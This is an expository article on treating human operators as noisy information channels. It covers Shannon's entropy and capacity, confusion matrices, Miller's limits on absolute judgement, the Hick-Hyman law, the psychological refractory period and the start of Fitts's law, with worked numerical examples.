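# The human operator as a noisy channel, and what information theory says about human error

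## What it means to treat an operator as a channel

The noisy-channel model describes a human operator, meaning anyone who receives a machine's signals or acts on them, in the terms engineers use for a telephone line. The operator takes in signals, passes on part of the information in them, and adds noise and delay. Since the 1940s, engineers and psychologists have applied the model to people who track targets, read instruments, press keys and answer alarms, which lets them measure all these tasks in the same unit, the bit. How far a number of bits explains or predicts the mistakes people make is much less settled.

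An anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War shows the basic arrangement. The gun and the motors that turn it are the plant, the control engineer's word for the thing being controlled. A sight displays the angle between the barrel and the target. The gunner, who is the operator, watches the sight and turns a handwheel, which is the control. This drives the motors, which swing the barrel and change the angle in the sight, and the gunner turns the wheel again. Any element of this loop can spoil the aim. For example, the barrel swings back and forth across the target if the motors respond too strongly or the gunner overcorrects.

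### The operator as a component

Wartime engineers could calculate whether a loop of motors and amplifiers would settle or oscillate if they had a description of how strongly each element's output followed its input, and with what delay. A history by the Cambridge University Engineering Department records that in 1942 the engineer Arnold Tustin lectured on one method for doing this, which the firm Metropolitan Vickers used for gun control. To include the gunner in the calculation, engineers needed the same kind of description of a person. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) traces manual control theory, the branch of control engineering that deals with people at the controls, to this need for models of people doing continuous military tasks.

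Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, tried to supply one. During the war he worked in a group with Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick that studied how the design of a system affects manual control, according to HFES, the American professional society for human factors. He also worked on flight simulation for the Royal Air Force, as Rolfe recounts in *Two Cambridge Inventors*. Craik died in May 1945, aged 31. The two papers that made the approach known appeared in 1947 and 1948 under the joint title "Theory of the human operator in control systems", with the subtitles "The operator as an engineering system" and "Man as an element in a control system".

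The 1947 paper gives an example of such a description. It claims, according to Gaines's summary in *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies*, that the operator's output is a sequence of separate "ballistic" movements, each of which runs its course once launched. The hand would then move in steps even when the target moves smoothly, which is something an engineer would also want to know about a motor.

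Engineers came to list people among the parts of a control system. *Control Systems*, a chapter of the British technical manual AP 1093E, names amplifiers, converters and human operators together as elements. Hollnagel and Lind later defined the control problem in a form that holds whether a person, a computer or both together make the decisions. Treating the operator as a component lets one calculation cover the whole loop. However, *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* acknowledges that models of this type represent what the operator does at the controls and mostly leave aside the physiology and psychology behind it. As a result, two quite different mental mechanisms can fit the same curve.

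### How Shannon's theory reached psychology

Strength of response and delay work well for describing a gunner following a target. They are less useful for describing a person who names a tone or reads a dial, and they provide no scale for comparing those tasks with tracking. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied such a scale, though for telegraphs, telephones and television. Shannon set meaning aside at the start. For the engineer, the actual message matters as one of a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for any of them. Sheridan's *Acquiring Information* describes the information in a message as how unexpected its content is to the recipient beforehand, and the information transmitted as the drop in that uncertainty once the message arrives.

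Psychologists picked this up quickly. In *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, Nelson lists early uses by Hick on choice reaction times in 1952, Attneave on the estimation of proportions in 1953, and McGill on the processing of data in 1954. The psychologist George Miller wrote of those years, with some irony, that a few psychologists whose work brought them into contact with communication engineers had begun to use words like "noise" and "channel capacity" in surprising contexts, and that their colleagues wanted to know what this "information" was.

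In the psychologists' version, the signal shown to the operator stands for the message sent, and the operator's response for the message received. Everything between the two, from eye to finger, is the channel.

### Entropy, equivocation and transmitted information

If signal x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy of the set of signals X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which signal will occur, in bits. It is zero when one signal is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n signals are equally likely. Shannon gave the example of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely letters. In practice, a sender who encodes Shannon's four letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 needs an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter.

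An experimenter presents each signal many times and counts how often the operator gives each response Y. The theory describes the operator entirely by the resulting table, called the confusion matrix. Each row covers one signal. If the operator always gives that signal the same response, all the counts in the row fall in one cell, and if the operator adds noise, they spread across several.

Shannon used the word noise narrowly, to mean variation in the response to the same signal, which no fixed correction can remove. A person who always reads a gauge ten units too high introduces distortion instead, and anyone who knows the habit can subtract ten. A constant bias therefore loses no information even though every reading is wrong, so the number of bits transmitted doesn't measure how correct the readings are.

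Equivocation is the uncertainty about the signal that remains once the response is known:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y).

Here p(x,y) is the probability that signal x and response y occur together, and p(x|y) is the probability that the signal was x given that the response was y. Transmitted information is the entropy of the signals less the equivocation:

T = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the second form, H(Y) is the variety in the responses, and H(Y|X) is the part of that variety that the signals do not account for, which is the noise. Both forms give the same number. T is zero when the responses are independent of the signals, and it equals H(X) when every response identifies its signal.

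Shannon justified equivocation with a thought experiment in which an observer sees both the input and the output of a channel and sends corrections to the receiving end over a separate line. The minimum capacity that line needs to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors equals the equivocation. Equivocation is therefore the amount of information someone else would have to add to correct the operator's output.

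### Two signals

In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, over a channel that flips 1 in 100. The channel transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. This uncertainty, called the equivocation, is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. Subtracting only the errors would give 500 bits a second for a channel whose output is pure chance, since about half the digits would still be right, even though it transmits no information.

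This is the binary symmetric channel: two signals, two responses, and the same error probability p for both signals. Write h(p) for the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The capacity of the channel is then 1 − h(p) bits per use. It falls steeply at first. An error rate of 1% reduces it by 8%, a rate of 10% reduces it by 47%, and a rate of 11% halves it. At 50% the capacity is zero. Above 50% it rises again, and an operator who is always wrong transmits a full bit per use, because the receiver can reverse each response.

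### Four signals, worked in full

Suppose an operator watches four equally likely signals, A to D, and responds correctly 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly across the other three responses. The confusion matrix for 1,200 trials would look like this.

| Signal | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 270 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 270 | 10 |
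| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 270 |

The entropy of the signals is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose the operator responds "A". Of the 300 "A" responses, 270 followed signal A and 10 followed each of the others. The uncertainty that remains has two parts. One is whether the response is right at all, which is worth h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The other arises only in the 10% of cases where it is wrong: the signal could then be any of three, and that is worth 0.1 × log₂ 3 = 0.158 bits. The columns are all alike, so the same sum holds for every response:

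T = 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 = 1.37 bits.

An operator who is right 90% of the time thus transmits about 69% of the available information. The pattern of errors also matters. If the operator confused only A with B and C with D, still 10% of the time, the 0.158-bit term would disappear and T would rise to 1.53 bits.

Real errors tend to cluster. Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, prints a confusion matrix for ten tones spaced 2 decibels apart, from 68 to 86 decibels. Of the 1,720 judgements, 898 (52%) are correct, and 702 of the 822 errors are only one step off. From these counts, the entropy of the signals is 3.31 bits and T is about 1.65 bits, so about half of the information is lost. A listener who could name just over three loudness levels without a mistake would transmit the same amount. The formula does not account for 70 decibels being next to 72, so shuffling the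 response labels would leave T unchanged.

### Capacity, and why an experiment gives only a lower bound

Capacity is the largest T that a channel allows over all ways of choosing its inputs:

C = max T, over all p(x).

Shannon showed that equally likely signals maximize T for a matrix as regular as the four-signal one, so its T of 1.37 bits is also its capacity. If signal A instead appears 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, T drops to 0.89 bits, even though the operator errs exactly as before and is still right 90% of the time.

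Measured transmission on one task is a lower bound on capacity, because the task may supply less information than the person could transmit. Somebody who never confuses two lamps transmits 1 bit each time one lights, and greater ability would not raise that figure. Pooling trials can also hide information. Laming points out that in long series of trials people's responses depend on earlier trials, and a single table of totals discards that structure. With few trials, however, chance patterns in the table look like a real association and inflate the estimate of T.

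A theorem of Shannon's justifies calling C a capacity. If a source produces information more slowly than C, some way of encoding it makes errors as rare as one likes; if the source runs faster than C, equivocation at least equal to the excess is unavoidable. The guarantee of rare errors mostly does not extend to the operator. Near-ideal codes work on long blocks of messages, which means waiting, and the gunner has to act on each movement of the target as it comes. Showing the four-signal operator less than 1.37 bits at a time would not remove the errors unless somebody also designed a code. Laming lists the theory's assumptions: infinitely long messages, storage that permits unlimited delay, a receiver who knows all the probabilities, and errors that all matter equally. Few control rooms meet any of them. An operator's capacity is best read as an upper limit on transmission, not as a rate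 below which work is free of errors.

### Continuous signals

A handwheel has no list of possible positions. For signals that vary continuously Shannon derived the capacity of the Gaussian channel:

C = B log₂ (1 + S/N) bits per second.

B is the bandwidth in hertz, or roughly how fast the signal can change. S is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise. The derivation again subtracts the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the output. It assumes that the noise is independent of the signal, has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and is equally strong at every frequency in the band. With a bandwidth of 1 hertz and a signal three times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is 2 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth at the same S/N doubles the capacity to 4. Reaching 4 by reducing the noise alone would require cutting its power to a fifth, since S/N has to rise from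 3 to 15. Researchers who apply this formula to a moving hand treat the scatter of the movements as N, and so assume that the scatter has the same properties as the noise in the derivation.

### What the operator loses stays lost

Suppose a technician sees one of two warnings, "pump stopped" or "valve shut", and enters "low flow" in the log for both. No analysis of the log, however clever, will recover which warning it was. The general result is the data-processing inequality. If a signal X leads to a response Y, and some later stage produces Z from Y alone, then

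T(X;Z) ≤ T(X;Y),

where T(X;Z) is the information that the final output carries about the signal. The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X splits in two ways:

T(X;Y) + T(X;Z|Y) = T(X;Z) + T(X;Y|Z).

A term with a vertical bar measures what one variable adds about X when the other is already known. Z comes from Y alone, so it adds nothing once Y is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so T(X;Z) cannot be larger than T(X;Y). Shannon stated the result for encoders and decoders. Laming quotes a version by the statistician Solomon Kullback: "There can be no gain of information by statistical processing of data."

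Losses also add up along a chain. If the four-signal operator passes each response to a colleague who errs in the same way, the final response is right 81% of the time and carries 1.01 bits, down from 1.37. The inequality applies upstream as well, so an operator cannot transmit more about the plant than the display shows. However, it applies only when the later stage works from Y alone. A computer that has its own flow sensor as well as the technician's log may well tell the pump from the valve.

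### How much, how noisily, how late

An operator can transmit too little information, add too much noise, or take too long to respond, and these limits vary separately. The listeners who judged ten tones transmitted 1.65 bits per judgement and were wrong 48% of the time, while the four-signal operator transmits 1.37 bits and is wrong 10% of the time. Which is better depends on whether a designer wants more information per signal or fewer wrong responses.

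Throughput is the information transmitted per second. Someone who handles the four signals at two a second has a throughput of 2.7 bits per second, while someone equally accurate who takes two seconds over each manages 0.69. Delay matters separately, because a response can be complete and accurate but still come too late. Shannon's theory does not penalize delay, and good codes even depend on it, but in a control loop delay can cause errors. A gunner who reproduces every movement of the target perfectly, but 0.3 seconds late, will point 3 degrees behind an aircraft that crosses the sky at 10 degrees a second, unless the gunner learns to aim ahead.

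## Telling signals apart and choosing a response

An operator who hears an alarm tone has to recognise which tone it is and then choose the matching action. Psychologists measured recognition and choice in separate experiments. They tested recognition by giving people as much time as they liked and counting the confusions. The choice experiments timed people's responses, mostly to signals that are hard to confuse, such as lamps in different places. The recognition experiments showed that people can distinguish only a limited number of bits per signal. Choice usually takes longer when there are more bits to resolve, but how much longer depends heavily on the task.

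### Naming one tone from a set

In an absolute-judgement experiment, a person hears or sees one stimulus at a time and has to name it without another to compare it with. The experimenter starts with a small set, say two tones numbered 1 and 2, and repeats the experiment with larger sets, because a small set may supply too little information to test the person. The confusion matrix for each set size gives a value of T. As long as the person makes no mistakes, T equals the entropy of the signals and rises by 1 bit whenever the set doubles. Once confusions begin, T falls below the entropy, and eventually it stops rising. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together experiments of this kind and took the level at which T stops rising as the person's capacity for that judgement.

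Irwin Pollack ran the experiment with tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz, spaced in equal logarithmic steps. Listeners answered each tone with a number and then learned the correct number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. Confusions were frequent with five or more, and with fourteen the listeners made many mistakes. T rose as fast as the entropy up to about 2 bits and then leveled off near 2.5. Fourteen equally likely tones supply 3.8 bits, so the remaining 1.3 bits are equivocation, about as much uncertainty as in a choice between two or three tones.

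Miller translated 2.5 bits into "about six" tones, since 2 to the power 2.5 is 5.7. The listeners' answers carried as much information as faultless naming of six tones would, but the listeners often made mistakes with only five. For a designer who wants alarms that operators almost never mix up, these mistakes are a better guide than the bit count, and they suggest using four tones at most.

Some people do far better. Miller mentions listeners with absolute pitch who can name 50 or 60 pitches, which is nearly 6 bits, and says he cannot explain how they do it.

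### Why wider spacing helps so little

Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 to test whether the close spacing of his tones was limiting T, but T hardly changed. A listener who can tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, still makes errors when naming all ten in a single set.

Listeners still confused the tones when they were spread further apart, which would not have happened if the ear added a fixed amount of noise to every tone. The scatter in their answers must therefore grow with the range of the whole set. This suggests that the limit comes less from hearing the tone than from placing it among the others from memory.

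The results for loudness are similar. Wendell Garner used sets of 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 intensities between 15 and 110 decibels, spaced them carefully, and allowed for differences between listeners and for the influence of the previous judgement. T levelled off at 2.3 bits, or about five loudnesses. The ten tones in Laming's matrix covered only 18 decibels and gave 1.65 bits. Garner's range was five times as wide, which would add about 2.4 bits if the amount of noise were fixed. The actual difference is 0.65 bits, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

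Miller lists results for many other attributes, including these:

| Attribute judged | Limit of T, in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line (fixed chord, brief view) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |
| Direction of a line (5-second view) | 3.3 | 10 |

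The pointer experiment also tested whether the limit came from the answers people were allowed to give. Harold Hake and Garner let some observers use any number from 0 to 100 and restricted others to the positions that could occur. The results were nearly the same. A later repetition with longer views of the pointer reached 3.9 bits, the highest value for any single attribute at the time.

Across all the attributes, the mean is 2.6 bits, or 6.5 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. This is the "seven" of Miller's title. Miller was struck by how narrow the range is, given how different the senses are. But the range is wide for somebody laying out a control panel, because the number of categories runs from 3 to 15 depending on the attribute.

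### Adding dimensions

People recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, so a limit of seven categories can't apply to everything. Miller argued that this is because faces and words differ in many respects at once, while the laboratory stimuli differed in only one. Experiments support this. People can distinguish more stimuli when two attributes vary, but the information they convey is less than the sum of what they convey for each attribute alone.

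| Judgement | Sum of the separate limits | Measured T |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a dot in a square (across and up) | 6.5 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 3.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Pitch and loudness | 4.8 bits | 3.1 bits |

Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a sound, among them frequency, intensity, duration and direction. Each property had five possible values, giving 15,625 different sounds. Listeners rated every property separately and transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. The sounds supplied 13.9 bits, so roughly half of the information was lost. In another test, the sounds had eight properties with only two values each, and listeners transmitted 6.9 of the 8 bits available, almost as much as in the first test and with much less confusion.

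Miller concludes that people can make fairly crude judgements of several things at once. Each attribute added to a stimulus increases the total information a person transmits but makes judgements of the other attributes less accurate.

### Coding lights and sounds

A panel that shows eight kinds of fault by brightness alone needs 3 bits from an attribute that carries 2.3, so operators will confuse some of the faults however long they look. A signal that is red or green, steady or flashing, and on the left or right also has eight combinations, but they are easier to tell apart because each difference is large.

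Attributes can also vary together. Charles Eriksen changed the size, brightness and hue of a stimulus in perfect correlation, so that any one of them was enough to identify it. Observers transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with an average of 2.7 when only one attribute varied, even though the extra attributes added no information to the signal. A warning lamp that grows larger and brighter as it turns from yellow to red uses the same effect.

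A designer may also be able to avoid absolute judgement. People can distinguish two things side by side much more finely than they can identify one alone, so a reference mark next to a gauge, or a standard tone before the alarm, turns the task into a comparison. Advance notice also helps. Miller cites an experiment in which observers reported one of three attributes more accurately when they knew beforehand which one to report.

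A designer cannot tell from any of these figures which signals people will confuse. Two alarm sets can have the same T even if people confuse two minor faults in one set and "fire" with "test" in the other. To choose between them, the designer needs the confusion matrix and some estimate of how serious each mistake would be.

### Why memory span is a different limit

People can also repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. This is a different limit, though Miller admits he once mistook the two for the same one. If they were the same, memory would hold a fixed number of bits, which was easy to test. Seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, carry about 23 bits. An English word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and a binary digit carries one. People should then be able to repeat back only two or three such words, but 23 binary digits.

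J. R. M. Hayes found that people could hold about five words or about nine binary digits in immediate memory. Five words contain 50 bits and nine binary digits contain 9, so the amount of information varies more than fivefold while the number of items less than doubles. Pollack repeated the work with a proper measure of T and got essentially the same result. Miller therefore expressed the limit on absolute judgement in bits and the limit on immediate memory in chunks, which are familiar units such as a word or a known number.

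The distinction matters because learning can make chunks bigger. A beginner in telegraphy first hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear whole letters, and then words. Sidney Smith demonstrated the effect with binary digits. Someone who renames 000 as 0, 001 as 1, and so on up to 111 as 7 can remember 101000100111001110 as 504716. Smith taught schemes of this kind to 20 people for five or ten minutes. Their spans for binary digits grew, but by less than calculated, because they lost digits while thinking about the translation. Smith himself could hold 12 digits from 0 to 7, and after long practice he repeated about 40 binary digits without error.

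The number of bits in a spoken instruction is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an operator will remember. The number of chunks is a better guide, but Miller points out that nobody had defined a chunk precisely. Five words are also about fifteen speech sounds, and whether to count the words or the sounds depends only on the listener's experience. An instruction that is three chunks to an experienced controller may be ten to a trainee.

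### From uncertainty to delay

Absolute judgement tasks don't measure response time, since people may take as long as they wish. Choice reaction time is the time someone takes to give the right response to one of several possible signals. Nineteenth-century researchers already knew that it grows with the number of signals. W. E. Hick in 1952 and Ray Hyman in 1953 related reaction time to entropy in what is now called the Hick-Hyman law, or often just Hick's law.

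The derivation needs two assumptions. Part of the reaction time, a, is the same for every signal, because nerves take time to conduct and fingers take time to move. In the rest, the operator gains information about the signal at a constant rate. If each bit takes b seconds and identifying the signal takes H bits on average, then

RT = a + bH.

For n equally likely signals, H is log₂ n, so each doubling of n, whether from two lamps to four or from four to eight, adds the same time, b.

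H is also the right quantity when some signals are more frequent than others, as a chain of yes-or-no decisions shows. Each binary digit in the code for Shannon's four letters can stand for one decision. The first is whether the letter is the most common one, the second is whether it is the next most common, and so on. The average number of decisions therefore equals the entropy, just as the average number of digits did. The brain need not work through such a list, because the law requires only that the average time per bit stay constant. Fitts made a related assumption about aimed movements.

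If the operator makes errors, the response has less than H bits of information about the signal. On the same reasoning T replaces H:

RT = a + bT.

This version is the bolder one. It implies that someone who hurries saves time in proportion to the information they give up.

### Hick's lamps and Hyman's lights

*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review for researchers in human-computer interaction, describes both designs. Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and connected a device that lit one at random every five seconds. Each of the participant's fingers rested on a Morse key that belonged to one lamp. In the first experiment, Hick was the only participant. He practised for more than 8,000 trials and then varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten. He discarded the wrong responses, so T equalled H.

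Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n, but log(n + 1) fitted better than log n. Hick explained the extra 1 by arguing that the operator must also decide whether any lamp has lit, so "no signal" counts as one more alternative. The extra 1 matters most with few lamps, raising the calculated information from 1 bit to 1.58 for two lamps but only from 3.32 to 3.46 for ten.

The second experiment tested the bolder version of the law. Hick and one other well-trained participant responded under instructions to let errors happen, as people do when they rush. Hick computed T from the table of lamps and responses, then converted it into the number of lamps a faultless operator would need to transmit the same amount. The reaction times, plotted against this reduced number, fitted the same curve as before, so the time saved by hurrying matched the information lost. The result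 needed confirmation because there were only two participants, one of them the experimenter. Fitts later found that it holds only up to about 0.6 bits of equivocation, beyond which errors destroy information faster than hurrying saves time.

Hick's first experiment could not show that uncertainty mattered rather than the plain number of lamps, because the two rose together. Hyman separated them. Participants responded to lights by voice, and Hyman varied H in three ways:

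- by changing the number of lights;
- by keeping the number fixed and lighting some more often than others;
- by making the order partly predictable, so that a certain light could, for example, only follow certain others.

In the last two cases, the same number of lights can carry less information. If any of four lights is equally likely to come next, H is 2 bits. If each light can be followed by only two of the four, both equally likely, H is 1 bit, even though all four still appear equally often. Reaction time rose roughly linearly with H from 0 to about 3 bits, whichever method Hyman used to vary H. This is the best evidence for putting entropy in the formula, because an explanation based only on the number of lights would predict no change in reaction time in the last two cases.

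### A worked example

Take a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit. These are convenient values and not constants of human nature.

| Task | Bits | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely signals | 1.00 | 0.35 s |
| Four equally likely signals | 2.00 | 0.50 s |
| Eight equally likely signals | 3.00 | 0.65 s |
| Four signals, one of them 70% of the time | 1.36 | 0.40 s |
| Four equally likely signals, hurried, 10% errors spread evenly | 1.37 | 0.41 s |

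Hurrying saves the operator 0.09 seconds per response, but it makes one response in ten wrong and lowers throughput. Careful work on four signals transmits 2 bits in 0.50 seconds, or 4 bits per second, while hurried work transmits 1.37 bits in 0.41 seconds, or 3.4 bits per second. Throughput falls because the operator spends the fixed time *a* on every response, however little information the response carries. For the same reason, throughput rises with the number of signals, towards a ceiling of 1/*b*, here 6.7 bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts human throughput in choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits per second.

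The law predicts how much information the operator loses under time pressure, but the error rate also depends on which signals the operator confuses. Suppose the operator in the example must answer within 0.35 seconds. That leaves 0.15 seconds for gaining information, which by the law is enough for 1 of the 2 bits. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong responses, a T of 1 bit means that about 19% of responses are wrong. If the operator can always tell whether the signal is one of A and B or one of C and D, but guesses within the pair, T is also 1 bit and 50% of responses are wrong. Fitts's finding suggests that a real operator would do worse than the law predicts, since the equivocation here is 1 bit.

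The law also describes an average, and individual signals can depart from it. A signal that comes up once in 64 trials carries 6 bits, so with these constants the chain of decisions would take 1.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues report that people respond to very improbable signals faster than the law predicts.

### Slopes that shrink to nothing

If the constant b measures how fast a person can take in information, it should depend on the operator rather than the task. Hick's task with lamps and keys gave a value of about 0.2 seconds per bit, as Liu and colleagues note, but other tasks gave values close to zero.

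J. A. Leonard ran the best-known of these in 1959. Participants rested their fingers on keys that could vibrate and pressed whichever one did. Choosing among eight keys took no longer than choosing between two. Frith and Done, in *Routes to action in reaction time tasks*, explain this by a direct route from touch to movement, in which the person doesn't have to look up the response. That route still involves some processing, because people react a good deal faster when there is only one possible key. Frith and Done ruled out the explanation that people in the one-key task anticipate the vibration. They suggest that people use a still faster route in that task, since they can prepare the movement beforehand and don't need to identify the signal.

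*Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) summarises experiments in which the delay before the eyes jumped to a target, or began to follow a moving one, was the same however many targets were possible. The delay was no shorter even when people knew the required movement in advance.

These tasks all have high compatibility, meaning that the response matches the signal naturally. Reading a digit aloud is highly compatible, unlike answering it with an arbitrary letter. G. H. Mowbray found that uncertainty had almost no effect when people read numerals aloud. In general, the more closely a display matches its controls, the smaller the slope b. Hick's irregular circle of lamps matched a row of fingers badly, which may be why the slope was still steep after 8,000 practice trials.

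Practice flattens the slope as well. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades had a subject practise a key-pressing task for about six months, after which reactions with more alternatives were as fast as those with two. A. T. Welford questioned this result, but other studies found similar effects. Knight and Dagnall saw the slope fall from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit in two months. After more than 75,000 trials, Robert Seibel found almost no difference in reaction time between 31 alternatives and 1,023. Teichner and Krebs (1972) analysed the published reaction times to visual signals and concluded that somewhat different functions hold after at least 3,000 practice trials than after fewer.

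Seibel's result is hard to reconcile with a channel of fixed capacity. The larger set carries 10 bits per signal and the smaller one 5, so at nearly equal reaction times throughput almost doubles. A slope of zero would make 1/b infinite. More plausibly, b measures the work of translating a particular set of signals into a particular set of responses, most of which good design and long practice remove. The law is still useful to designers, because a steep slope is a sign that the display and controls fit each other poorly or that operators need more training. However, the value of b in one control room does not carry over to another.

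Liu and colleagues also object to the popular use of the law by interface designers to justify splitting a long list of choices into short menus. According to the formula, splitting the list makes choosing slower. One choice among eight items takes a + 3b. Choosing between two menus and then among four items takes (a + b) + (a + 2b), which is longer by a. With the constants used above, the split list takes 0.85 seconds instead of 0.65. Short menus may still help people who have to search a long list by eye, but visual search is a separate process that takes its own time.

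### Surprise that entropy does not count

Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Human information processing in complex networks*, returned to Hyman's idea of a partly predictable order. Participants watched a row of five squares and pressed the keys for the one or two that turned red, which gives 15 possible signals. Each signal was a node in a network, and the next signal was a random choice among its neighbours. The signal after one with k neighbours therefore carried log₂ k bits. Each person responded to 1,500 signals.

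With 177 participants, each additional bit added 32 milliseconds to the reaction time and 0.3% to the number of errors. The averages lay almost on a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99, but averaging over many people and signals removes most of the scatter, so single reactions are far less predictable than this figure suggests. The slope is about a sixth of Hick's, as one would expect when the display points directly to the keys. In this task, uncertainty slowed people much more than it reduced their accuracy. Somebody who moves from 1-bit to 3-bit signals takes 64 milliseconds longer to react and makes only 0.6% more mistakes.

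The researchers then gave every signal exactly four neighbours, so that every step carried 2 bits. Reaction times still varied, which entropy alone cannot explain. In one network, the signals formed tightly connected clusters with a few links between them. People were slower and made more errors when the sequence crossed from one cluster to another, or moved along a cluster's edge, than when it stayed deep inside one. Overall, they were faster on this network than on random networks with the same number of links.

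Lynn and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect. Write p for the true probability of a signal and q for the probability the person expects. The signal then carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise for that person, and the average surprise is

Σ p log₂(1/q) = H + D, where D = Σ p log₂(p/q).

D is never negative, and it is zero only if the person's expectations are exactly right. Suppose four signals are equally likely, three in the present cluster and one outside it, and a person assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of the three and 0.1 to the one outside. The signal outside the cluster then carries 3.3 bits of surprise, and each of the others carries 1.7. The average is 2.13 bits, 0.13 more than the entropy of 2 bits.

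People could acquire such expectations by blurring their memory of recent signals, so that a signal two or three steps back also seems to predict the next one. Most short sequences that start inside a cluster stay there, so people would underestimate how likely the links out of it are. The researchers estimated the amount of blur from each person's reaction times. About 10% of people had accurate expectations, 21% had expectations that bore no resemblance to the network, and the rest fell in between. Because these estimates come from the same kind of data that the model explains, the model's close numerical fit is weaker evidence than the order of the effects, which any moderate blur would produce.

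An operator can therefore take different times to answer two alarms with the same true probability. An engineer can compute H from the plant's records, but estimating D requires knowing what the operator expects, which differs from person to person.

### When a second signal follows closely

In all these experiments the operator deals with one signal before the next arrives. In 1952 Welford studied what happens when two signals come in quick succession and each needs its own fast response. The second response is late, and each millisecond taken off the interval between the signals adds about a millisecond to the second reaction time. Welford called this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief time in which a nerve that has just fired cannot fire again.

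Welford explained the delay in responding to a second signal by proposing a single central channel that handles one signal at a time, so the second has to wait. The four-signal operator from the worked example takes 0.5 seconds to respond to each signal. If a second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first and has to wait until the first response is complete, it waits 0.4 seconds and then takes another 0.5 seconds, for a reaction time of 0.9 seconds.

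A later version of the theory places the queue only at the choice of a response, so people can still take in the second signal while they decide about the first. Suppose that, of the 0.5 seconds, perceiving the signal takes 0.1, choosing a response takes 0.3 and moving takes 0.1. The operator finishes choosing the first response at 0.4 seconds. The second signal, which arrived at 0.1 seconds, has been ready since 0.2, so it waits 0.2 seconds rather than 0.4, and its reaction time is 0.7 seconds. Both versions predict the millisecond-for-millisecond trade-off that Welford observed, but the delay disappears when the signals are 0.5 seconds apart if the whole response blocks the channel, and 0.3 seconds apart if only the choice does.

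Researchers still dispute whether such a queue is unavoidable. Experimenters usually tell participants to give the first task priority over the second, and some of the waiting may come from following that instruction.

An average information rate does not show this kind of delay. An operator who receives ten four-way alarms a minute has to transmit only a third of a bit per second, far below the 4 bits per second that the same person manages in the worked example. If two of those alarms sound 0.1 seconds apart, the second response still comes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds late. Delaying the second alarm until half a second after the first would let the operator start on it immediately, but the response would come no sooner, because the alarm itself would sound later.

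## Measuring aimed movements in bits

An operator who has to reach for a control needs time to move as well as time to choose a response, and the movement can miss. The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed that people make such movements at a roughly constant rate in bits per second. Hitting a small or distant target requires more information, so it takes longer. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe this model, Fitts's law, as the most widespread way of modelling human motor performance, and they call the channel behind it hypothetical.

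### Tapping between two plates

In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, Fitts (1954) asked 16 college men to tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus, as often as they could in 15 seconds. The plates were 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 inches wide, and their centres were 2, 4, 8 or 16 inches apart. Error plates on either side of each target caught taps that fell short or went too far. Fitts told the men to put accuracy before speed, and with a light stylus they missed only 1.2% of the time.

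The average movement took between 0.18 seconds, for the widest plates at the shortest distance, and 0.73 seconds, for the narrowest plates at the longest. What mattered was the ratio of distance to width. When both doubled, the time hardly changed:

| Distance | Width | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in | 0.25 in | 0.39 s |
| 4 in | 0.5 in | 0.37 s |
| 8 in | 1 in | 0.36 s |
| 16 in | 2 in | 0.39 s |

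This helped explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. Some had found that quick movements take about the same time whatever their length, and others that longer movements take longer. The first group had mostly studied movements that did not have to end at a precise point, so people could be less precise as the distance grew.

Fitts measured the difficulty of a movement with an index:

ID = log₂ (2A/W) bits.

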